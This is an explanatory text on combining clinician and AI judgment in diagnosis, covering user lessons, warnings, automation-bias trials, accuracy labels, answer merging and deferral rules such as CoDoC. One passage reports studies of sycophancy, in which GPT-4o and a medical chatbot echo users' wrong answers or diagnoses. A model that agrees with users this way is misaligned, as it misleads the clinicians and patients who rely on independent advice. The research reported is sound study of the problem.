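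The method starts with data on people as well as on the AI. Some people do the task alone, and some do it with the AI but without lessons, which shows when they normally rely on it. A program then converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers, and searches for regions of neighbouring cases where a different habit would prevent errors. The value of a region is

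gain = errors with users' present habit − errors with the recommended habit.

Suppose the AI gets 36 of the 40 images in a region right, while people get 24 right and usually ignore the AI. Advising them to use the AI there would prevent 12 errors. If they already relied on it there, the advice would have no value.

The program can also set a minimum and maximum size for a region and require that the same advice be best for most of its cases. This last requirement limits what Bansal and colleagues, describing error boundaries, called stochasticity.

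A language model then drafts a description of the region from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside. The program looks for the outside example that fits the draft best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the language model uses both to revise the draft. One region contained images of empty highways at night. The first draft mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic. After the program found a busy city street that resembled the draft, the language model changed the description to an uncongested highway at night.

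In each lesson, the user works on one case from a region, sees the AI's answer, and learns whether each of them was right. The user then reads the region's description, how accurate people and the AI are there, and the advice to use or ignore the AI. Users repeat the lessons they get wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. The second used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5.

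| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Both lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points, and the trained users scored higher than people or AI alone. They also used the AI's answer more often, for 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. More trust alone can't explain the improvement. People and AI were about equally accurate, so following the AI more often at random would have changed accuracy little.

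Practice might explain some of the improvement. Another group had lessons with the same practice and feedback but no descriptions, on regions chosen by an older method. That group scored 80.4%, 2.2 points below the group with full lessons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for teaching with real examples than for the descriptions.

The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the AI was far more accurate than people on this task, and that GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements that it could not determine an answer. These statements may already have given users the warning they needed.

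The search for regions also has limits. The researchers tested it on simulated data in which they had set in advance where people and the AI would fail. The regions it found scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Its advice can still reduce errors, but a hospital should not assume that such a list contains every important weak spot.

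In an earlier version of the lessons, users had to describe the regions in their own words. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the others. Many people therefore need someone else to describe the pattern, even when the examples are well chosen.

### Warnings about individual cases

A warning appears whenever a case falls in a known weak spot, as the messages in the woodpecker experiment did. The user therefore does not have to remember a description of the weak spot or recognise the cases it covers.

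Cabrera and colleagues argue that a good message should be simple, concern failures that are common or serious, and help the user decide what to do. The last condition may explain why their messages did not help people correct the AI on fake hotel reviews. People told that the AI is usually wrong about a certain kind of review still can't tell for themselves whether the review is fake. For birds, a message could name two species that the AI confuses, which also suggests the alternative answer.

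People who saw the messages on fake reviews began with about the same accuracy as those who had only the AI, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each case. The messages changed how people used the AI, but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted it or how helpful they found it.

Some of Mozannar and colleagues' users received a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever a case fell in one of the regions. People who got recommendations but no lessons scored 81.4% on traffic lights, not significantly higher than people without recommendations. On the exam questions, they scored about five points lower than people with the AI alone and took six seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Combining recommendations with lessons was no better. On traffic lights, this group used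 the AI's answer for 66.5% of images, far more than any other group, but scored lower than people who had only the lessons.

Clinicians who see many warnings may stop reading them. If the AI is wrong about a fifth of the patients who trigger a warning, four out of five warnings will appear beside a correct answer. Clinicians who replace the AI's answer with their own judgment at every warning must be right about more than 80% of these patients to do better than the AI.

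Warnings may be more useful to people who control a machine continuously, because they can prepare to take over. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that people and AI performed better together when users received explanations of the AI's weaknesses. The result may not carry over to diagnosis, because a radiologist usually judges each patient separately, while an operator in a control task has to keep responding as conditions change.

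### Training physicians to be critical

AI literacy courses usually teach how language models work, how to write instructions for them, and why their answers need checking. A trial by Qazi and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. Its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's diagnostic advice and their usual reference sources.

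The researchers randomly gave half of the physicians the original advice and the other half advice with errors inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The differences in the table are adjusted, so they don't exactly match the gap between the two scores.

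| Measure | Original advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores seem to cover all six cases, so they understate the harm in the three where the AI's advice contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the group given flawed advice had the right leading diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Physicians still often reached the right diagnosis despite the errors, perhaps sometimes because they had not consulted the AI.

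The trial shows that trained physicians can still overrely on an AI, but everyone in it had taken the course, so it can't show whether untrained physicians would have lost more accuracy. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 physicians, also included only people with AI training. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give some in each group flawed AI advice.

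Physicians also can't learn from a general course which three of six cases are flawed. The course can only encourage them to check every answer, which takes time and is hard to keep up when the AI is nearly always right. Errors were far more frequent in this trial than most clinicians would encounter, so the average loss was larger than it would be in practice. If physicians lost 29 points of accuracy on flawed cases and the AI was wrong for 6% of patients, their overall accuracy would fall by less than two points. But physicians who rarely see an error may be less alert than those who see three in an hour.

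*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) compared two kinds of training in a small trial outside medicine. It studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items for imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then gave a final answer. After two such tasks, they all watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. Some then learned general rules for writing clear instructions, while the others learned to leave their own assumptions out of their questions, ask for criticism and demand evidence.

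When people's first rankings contained more wrong items, so did the AI's advice. After the special training, the AI's odds of repeating a wrong item in the same position were about a quarter of those in the comparison group. But the AI was no less likely to repeat wrong items somewhere in its ranking, and people's final answers were no more accurate.

The custom medical chatbot tested by Everett and colleagues also had this weakness, often repeating the physician's diagnoses when it answered second. Physicians can reduce the problem by asking for the AI's opinion before giving theirs. Doing so makes the AI's advice more independent but doesn't show them when it is wrong.

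### Labels with accuracy by patient group

A label could at least show clinicians which patients an AI serves badly. Two American agencies have asked makers for this kind of information. In January 2024, the federal office that certifies electronic health record systems published a rule on the predictive tools supplied with them. From January 2025, developers had to give users access to information about each tool, including measures of its validity and fairness. In December 2025, the office proposed removing this requirement.

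The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that makers report performance in relevant patient groups. The guidance also included an example model card, a short summary of what a model is for, how its developers trained it and how well it performs.

Publishing accuracy figures doesn't ensure that people can use them. Everyone in Mozannar and colleagues' experiments, including people who had no lessons, first saw a card much like these labels. For the traffic-light task, it gave the AI's overall accuracy as 78%, with 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four, and 86% for those with none. But a person had to know whether the image contained a traffic light to look up the right figure, and that was the question they were trying to answer. Categories that were easier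 to recognise, such as daytime or overcast weather (75%), were less informative.

Medical labels can have the same flaw. A label might list the software's detection rate as 95% for large tumours and 60% for small ones. A radiologist can't tell which figure applies until they have found the tumour, and by then they no longer need the warning. Figures broken down by age, sex or the presence of an implant are easier to use because the clinician knows these details before making the diagnosis. Knowing how often a positive or negative result is correct in each group would help even more, since the clinician has that result on the screen.

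People who saw the card and worked with the AI, but had no lessons, scored 77.2% on traffic lights, slightly less than people or AI alone. Nobody worked without the card, so its own effect is unknown. Kovach and colleagues did make that comparison, and found that showing people the AI's accuracy in each age group hardly changed how they used its advice. Agarwal's radiologists also misused the AI despite having performance figures. None of these experiments tested a label at the bedside, where a clinician would have to remember it or look it up while treating a patient.

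Users can learn something about where an AI fails from descriptions of failing cases, lessons built on real examples, and confidence that is lower for wrong answers. Explanations of single answers, displays of agreement and general courses mostly affect how much people trust or question the AI. Unlike these, the more specific remedies require somebody to first test the AI on enough patients of each kind to find its weak spots, and to test it again after every update.

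## Combining clinician and AI without relying on the user's mental model

A hospital can also use a rule, instead of the clinician's judgment, to decide whether to trust the clinician or the AI. The clinician then doesn't need to know where the AI fails. But someone has to fit the rule to past cases that both the clinician and the AI have answered, and a rule that works for the average patient may not work for an unusual one.

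### Merging two answers

One kind of rule merges the clinician's and the AI's answers statistically. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), this works only if each is right more often when more confident and the two make different errors.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) turned these conditions into a model in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. The model assumes that the person and the AI each score every possible answer, and that the right answer tends to score highest. It uses cases with known answers to estimate how clearly each member's scores pick out the right answer and how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated (*ρ*). For a new case, it combines the AI's probabilities with the person's answer and confidence (low, medium or high) to calculate which answer is most likely to be right.

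Let *d* measure how clearly the right answer stands out in one member's scores. For two equally good members, the merged scores have

*d*(merged) = *d* × √(2 ÷ (1 + *ρ*)).

If *ρ* is 1, the second member adds nothing. If two members each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, their merged accuracy under the model is about 82% when *ρ* is 0.7, 84% when it is 0.4, and 88% when it is 0.

Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 distorted photographs of objects and animals, which 145 people and five image-recognition AIs sorted into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people or two AIs, but only about 0.4 between a person and an AI. Mixed pairs could therefore outperform pairs of people and pairs of AIs, but only when the person and the AI were about equally accurate.

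Confidence mattered a great deal. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time with the full model, but only 63.6% when the model ignored both members' confidence and did not correct for the categories each tended to confuse. Asking a clinician to add "low", "medium" or "high" to a diagnosis takes almost no effort, although the participants here were classifying photographs of things like bears and ovens, not diagnosing patients.

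### Physicians and language models on 2,133 cases

Merging answers is harder when physicians can write down any diagnosis, because two physicians may use different words for the same disease. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used software to match every answer to a standard medical vocabulary. They had 40,762 lists of diagnoses for 2,133 written cases from physicians, most of them still in training. They also asked five language models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

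Each diagnosis then received a score:

score = sum over members of (member's weight ÷ rank the member gave it).

Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, and a model with a weight of 1.5 lists heart failure first and pulmonary embolism second. Pulmonary embolism scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, heart failure 1.5 and pneumonia 0.5. The merged answer is pulmonary embolism, even though the model has more weight and listed heart failure first.

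The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each time a member was right, its weight rose by the share of the group that was wrong. All physicians shared one weight because many had answered only a few cases.

One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, which is complementary performance. Larger groups that mixed physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

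Physicians and models make different errors, which explains much of this. Depending on the model, its list omitted the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place, so even with the best model, a physician could supply the missing diagnosis in about one case in ten. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they also named the same wrong disease less often than two models did. As a result, points accumulated on the right diagnosis while wrong answers were spread over many diseases.

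Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit for clinical practice, because editors picked the cases partly for their teaching value and may have left out many ordinary ones. The best model also improved least when combined with physicians, so adding physicians' input may help today's much stronger models less.

They did not test whether all patient groups benefited. Giving the model the same weight for every patient could harm a group that physicians diagnose better than the model does. If the physician's and the model's lists share no diagnoses, the model's first choice always outranks the physician's, 1.5 to 1, even for patients the physician usually diagnoses correctly.

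### How CoDoC decides who answers

Merging requires a clinician to answer every case, and deferral saves some of that work. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a deferral system from Google. CoDoC works with a finished AI that the hospital can't alter, as is usual with approved medical software.

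CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. From these it estimates, for each possible score, how often the clinician and the AI are right about sick patients and about healthy ones. Few past patients have exactly the same score, so it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores. It then calculates, for each score,

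advantage of deferring = *λ* × change in sensitivity + (1 − *λ*) × change in specificity,

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the importance the hospital gives to finding disease. If the advantage is positive at a new patient's score, a clinician reads the image without the AI. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past patients, 200 are sick. Fifty patients score just above the AI's threshold for a positive result, but only 10 of them are sick. A clinician would detect 8 of the 10 and clear 32 of the 40 healthy patients. Deferring these cases to the clinician therefore loses 2 of 200 detections, or 1 point of sensitivity, and gains 32 of 800 correct all-clears, or 4 points of specificity. If *λ*, the weight on sensitivity, is 0.5, deferring has a 1.5-point advantage, so the clinician decides these cases. If *λ* is 0.9, the advantage is −0.5 points, so the AI's results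 stand. The hospital has to choose *λ* explicitly, whereas clinicians rarely put a number on how they weigh missed disease against false alarms.

Dvijotham and colleagues simulated CoDoC on past mammograms. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Screening programme | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, set to find more cancers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 95.1% |
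| UK, set to reduce false alarms | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| New York | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |

The British clinicians worked in pairs, with a third reader to settle disagreements. Of the 25,856 women in the UK test, 414 had cancer within 39 months. CoDoC's first setting would have found about 14 more of these cancers than the clinicians did, with about 250 more false alarms. The other setting would have found about as many cancers as the clinicians did, with about 200 fewer false alarms, and reduced human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper reports a 25% fall in false alarms, though the figures in its table imply about 20%. The New York result is less certain because that test included only about 30 cancers.

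CoDoC didn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested it with five commercial AIs that use chest X-rays to select people in Bangladesh for tuberculosis testing. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of them but gave no improvement for the two most accurate. For those two, even fitting the rule to the test cases, which gives it an unfair advantage, produced almost no improvement. Their scores did not indicate when a radiologist would do better, and more data would not have changed that.

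### Clinicians who receive only the deferred cases

All of these simulations assume that clinicians would read a case the same way whether it was deferred to them or mixed in with all the others. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, give reasons to doubt this. They applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, using training data in which 3.2% of the images belonged to the rarer class. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, those cases included 38% to 48% of that class. At these rates, if 32 of 1,000 patients had a rare condition, a clinician would see 12 to 15 of them among 100 deferred cases, compared with about 3 among 100 random ones.

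Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 online participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were in the majority. After a long run of identical answers, participants seem to have doubted their judgment and wrongly switched to the other answer. Nobody had warned them that the mix might be uneven, and a warning might have prevented the drop in accuracy. Radiologists, who are used to long runs of normal images, may react differently.

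Knowing that an AI has declined to answer may also affect clinicians. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI, cites 2025 research by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. A rule for assigning cases that was fitted to readings made before the rule was introduced would overestimate these clinicians' accuracy and send them too many cases.

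### Rare groups under an average rule

CoDoC uses only the AI's score, so it handles two patients with the same score the same way, even if the AI is much less reliable for one of them. In the table's hypothetical example, 840 patients have scores so clear that it seems safe to let the AI decide without a clinician.

| | Rare group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 | 800 | 840 |
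| AI right | 30 (75%) | 784 (98%) | 814 (97%) |
| Clinician would be right | 34 (85%) | 720 (90%) | 754 (90%) |

A rule fitted to maximize total correct diagnoses assigns all 840 patients to the AI, which diagnoses 60 more of them correctly than the clinician would. But in the rare group, the AI diagnoses only 30 patients correctly, fewer than the 34 the clinician would.

Real AIs make confident errors of this kind. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied AIs that answer only when they are confident. One checked chest X-rays for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so an AI can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It can then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be still undiagnosed.

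In all five datasets that Jones and colleagues tested, average accuracy rose as the AI answered fewer cases, but the worst-served group gained less than the others or lost accuracy. In a language task, for example, when the AI answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. The gaps shrank when they trained the AI to be about equally accurate for every group, but this required knowing which group each training case belonged to.

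Deferral can also protect a group of patients for whom the AI performs poorly. In the UK mammograms, the AI raised many more false alarms than the human reader among women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases to clinicians without knowing their ages, which made up much of the difference, though it still did not outperform the reader for this group.

A hospital could fit a separate rule for each group if it had enough cases. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the UK rule on 12,169 mammograms, 243 of them from women with cancer. At the same cancer rate, a group that makes up 5% of these women would include about 12 cancers. If the AI found 8 of the 12, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in the group would run from 39% to 86%. The rule would also have to divide those 12 cancers further, because it needs separate estimates for different scores. Collecting 243 cancers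 from this group would require screening all women until there were about 243,000 mammograms.

### Newer rules

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, add another option. Their rule can assign a finding to the AI, to an unaided radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. They tested it on the 324 chest X-rays from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who had advised against giving radiologists the AI's help in most cases.

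The AI, the radiologists, and the radiologists with AI were each right about 92% of the time. Ordinary deferral did no better, at 92.0%. With the extra option, accuracy reached 97.5%, and the rule sent 38% of cases to a radiologist. This was the best of many versions on a small collection, and the "radiologist" was the pooled opinion of several people. The rule did equally well when its only input was which of 14 findings was in question, so it may amount to a list of the best reader for each finding. Such a list would be easy to use but would not protect a rare group of patients.

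*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar rule for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at recognising early scarring. The rule reduced the number of cases needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

Language models may also have the option of requesting missing information before they answer or defer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested this on synthetic cases, but it could not count deferring as a right answer because it had no clinically validated way to label a deferral as correct.

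### Prospective trials in breast screening

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a simpler rule on 31,301 women in Spain. Each woman's mammogram went through two parallel processes. In the standard process, two radiologists read it independently. In the other, AI software cleared the examinations it rated low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI process reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the trial summary reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer.

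OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI process found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198. Of the 252 cancers found in total, 54 were found only by the AI process and 24 only by standard reading. In 11 cases, the AI process missed a cancer because the software had rated the woman low risk and no radiologist looked. Nine of these 11 women had had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. If most women in the trial had ordinary mammograms, tomosynthesis is a weak spot for the AI process, and a hospital could avoid it by having radiologists read every tomosynthesis examination.

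The trial supports the whole process, not the rule alone, because radiologists also had the AI's help with the examinations they read. It had no AI-only arm, so it can't show complementary performance.

In other programmes, at least one radiologist still reads every woman's mammogram. In the Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues, the AI sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how 119 radiologists in Germany used software that labelled an examination normal or suspicious only when it was confident. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with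 this software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women for further tests. The German study did not assign women at random, so other differences could explain part of the gain.

Rules based on an AI's score can fail at a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service and found no systematic differences between demographic groups. When the researchers then ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting care, the data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold, and a deferral rule would have needed refitting too.

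### Auditing for shared errors

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser propose a hospital-wide rule for deciding which types of case clinicians may use an AI for. Clinicians and a fixed version of the AI diagnose the same cases separately, and evaluators count the errors they share on each type of case. If shared errors are concentrated in certain types, the hospital restricts the AI to the others. Evaluators then repeat the audit with clinicians using the AI, because interacting with it can make their errors and the AI's more alike.

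Amoei and colleagues recommend asking an independent second clinician when the first clinician and the AI disagree. In their hypothetical audit, only the first clinician or only the AI was right in 14% of cases. The second clinician would have to choose correctly in more than 57% of these cases for the team to outperform the AI. One who made the same errors as the first would choose correctly in only 43%, so a colleague with the same training and habits may add little.

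A similar arrangement reduced human work in eye care. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* paired an AI with one human reader and sent disagreements to arbitration. In selected settings, this was about as accurate as using two human readers.

The hard part of the audit is showing that the clinician and the AI do not share errors. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, chance would produce about 7 shared errors in 1,000 cases, so the limit is about 8.5. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit, which requires no more than 2 shared errors. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

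Nearly all the other small audits of such a pair would be inconclusive, and the hospital would have to examine more cases or restrict the AI. A pair whose errors coincided twice as often as expected by chance would clearly fail the audit only about half the time.

Passing the audit is much harder for small groups. In an audit of 1,000 cases, a group that makes up 5% of patients has 50. Even if none of the 50 were a shared error, the confidence interval would extend to about 7%, while the limit is below 1%. At the same error rates, an audit would need at least about 450 patients from the group to have any chance of passing, and 20,000 of them, or 400,000 patients overall, to reach the 60% pass rate. An audit can reveal that a small group has very many shared errors, but a hospital of ordinary size can't use it to show that the group is safe.

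The limit may also be too strict. The AI in Amoei and colleagues' example fails because it and the clinician are wrong together 2.1 times as often as expected by chance. Yet choosing the correct answer whenever either of them has it would be six points more accurate than using the AI alone. A hospital that cares about accuracy should also ask how many of its clinicians' errors the AI could correct, and whether they would accept those corrections.

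### Skill, responsibility and cost

Clinicians who stop deciding cases may lose the skill. This objection applies mainly to deferral, since merging and the audit both require clinicians to form their own opinion first. A hospital can reduce the problem by sending clinicians a random sample of the cases the AI would have kept. If the AI keeps 600 of 1,000 cases, a 5% sample adds 30 readings, which may be too few to preserve anyone's skill. The sample would also reveal some of the AI's errors and make the deferred caseload less lopsided.

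A rule also leaves out information that only the clinician has. For example, CoDoC can't factor in a lump that a woman mentioned to the radiographer. The hospital could let any member of staff request a human reading but not cancel one. This would still rely on staff's judgment, but a mistaken request would only waste time.

Responsibility is harder to settle. In Spain, the AI wrongly rated 11 women as low risk, and no radiologist made that error because none read their scans. British regulations require a trained person to evaluate every X-ray, which would presumably prevent CoDoC from clearing mammograms alone, despite its results there. Amoei and colleagues propose naming people who can pause the AI and must order a new audit after any major update or safety problem. This would make someone responsible for the system, but it doesn't determine who is accountable to an individual patient.

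Defenders of deferral can reply that the usual process also harms patients. In the Spanish trial, standard reading missed 54 cancers that the AI process found, more than twice as many as the AI process missed. This is a strong argument for the AI process, but a woman whose cancer it missed is still entitled to an explanation.

Another option is to leave the final decision with a physician. Zöller and colleagues suggest testing their merged diagnoses as recommendations to the physician in charge. That keeps responsibility clear, but the physician must then judge when to trust the recommendation, which the merging rule was meant to make unnecessary.

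The methods require different amounts of work. Merging saves no clinical time because a clinician still answers every case. Deferral can save a lot of time, but the hospital needs past cases with confirmed diagnoses and must refit the rule when the AI or the patients change. If a specialist needs ten minutes to establish the right diagnosis in each case, an audit of 1,000 cases takes about 167 hours and one of 20,000 takes about 3,300, or roughly two years of full-time work. Twenty hospitals could share the larger audit, but the pooled result might not hold for the clinicians at any one of them, so Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to use its own cases.
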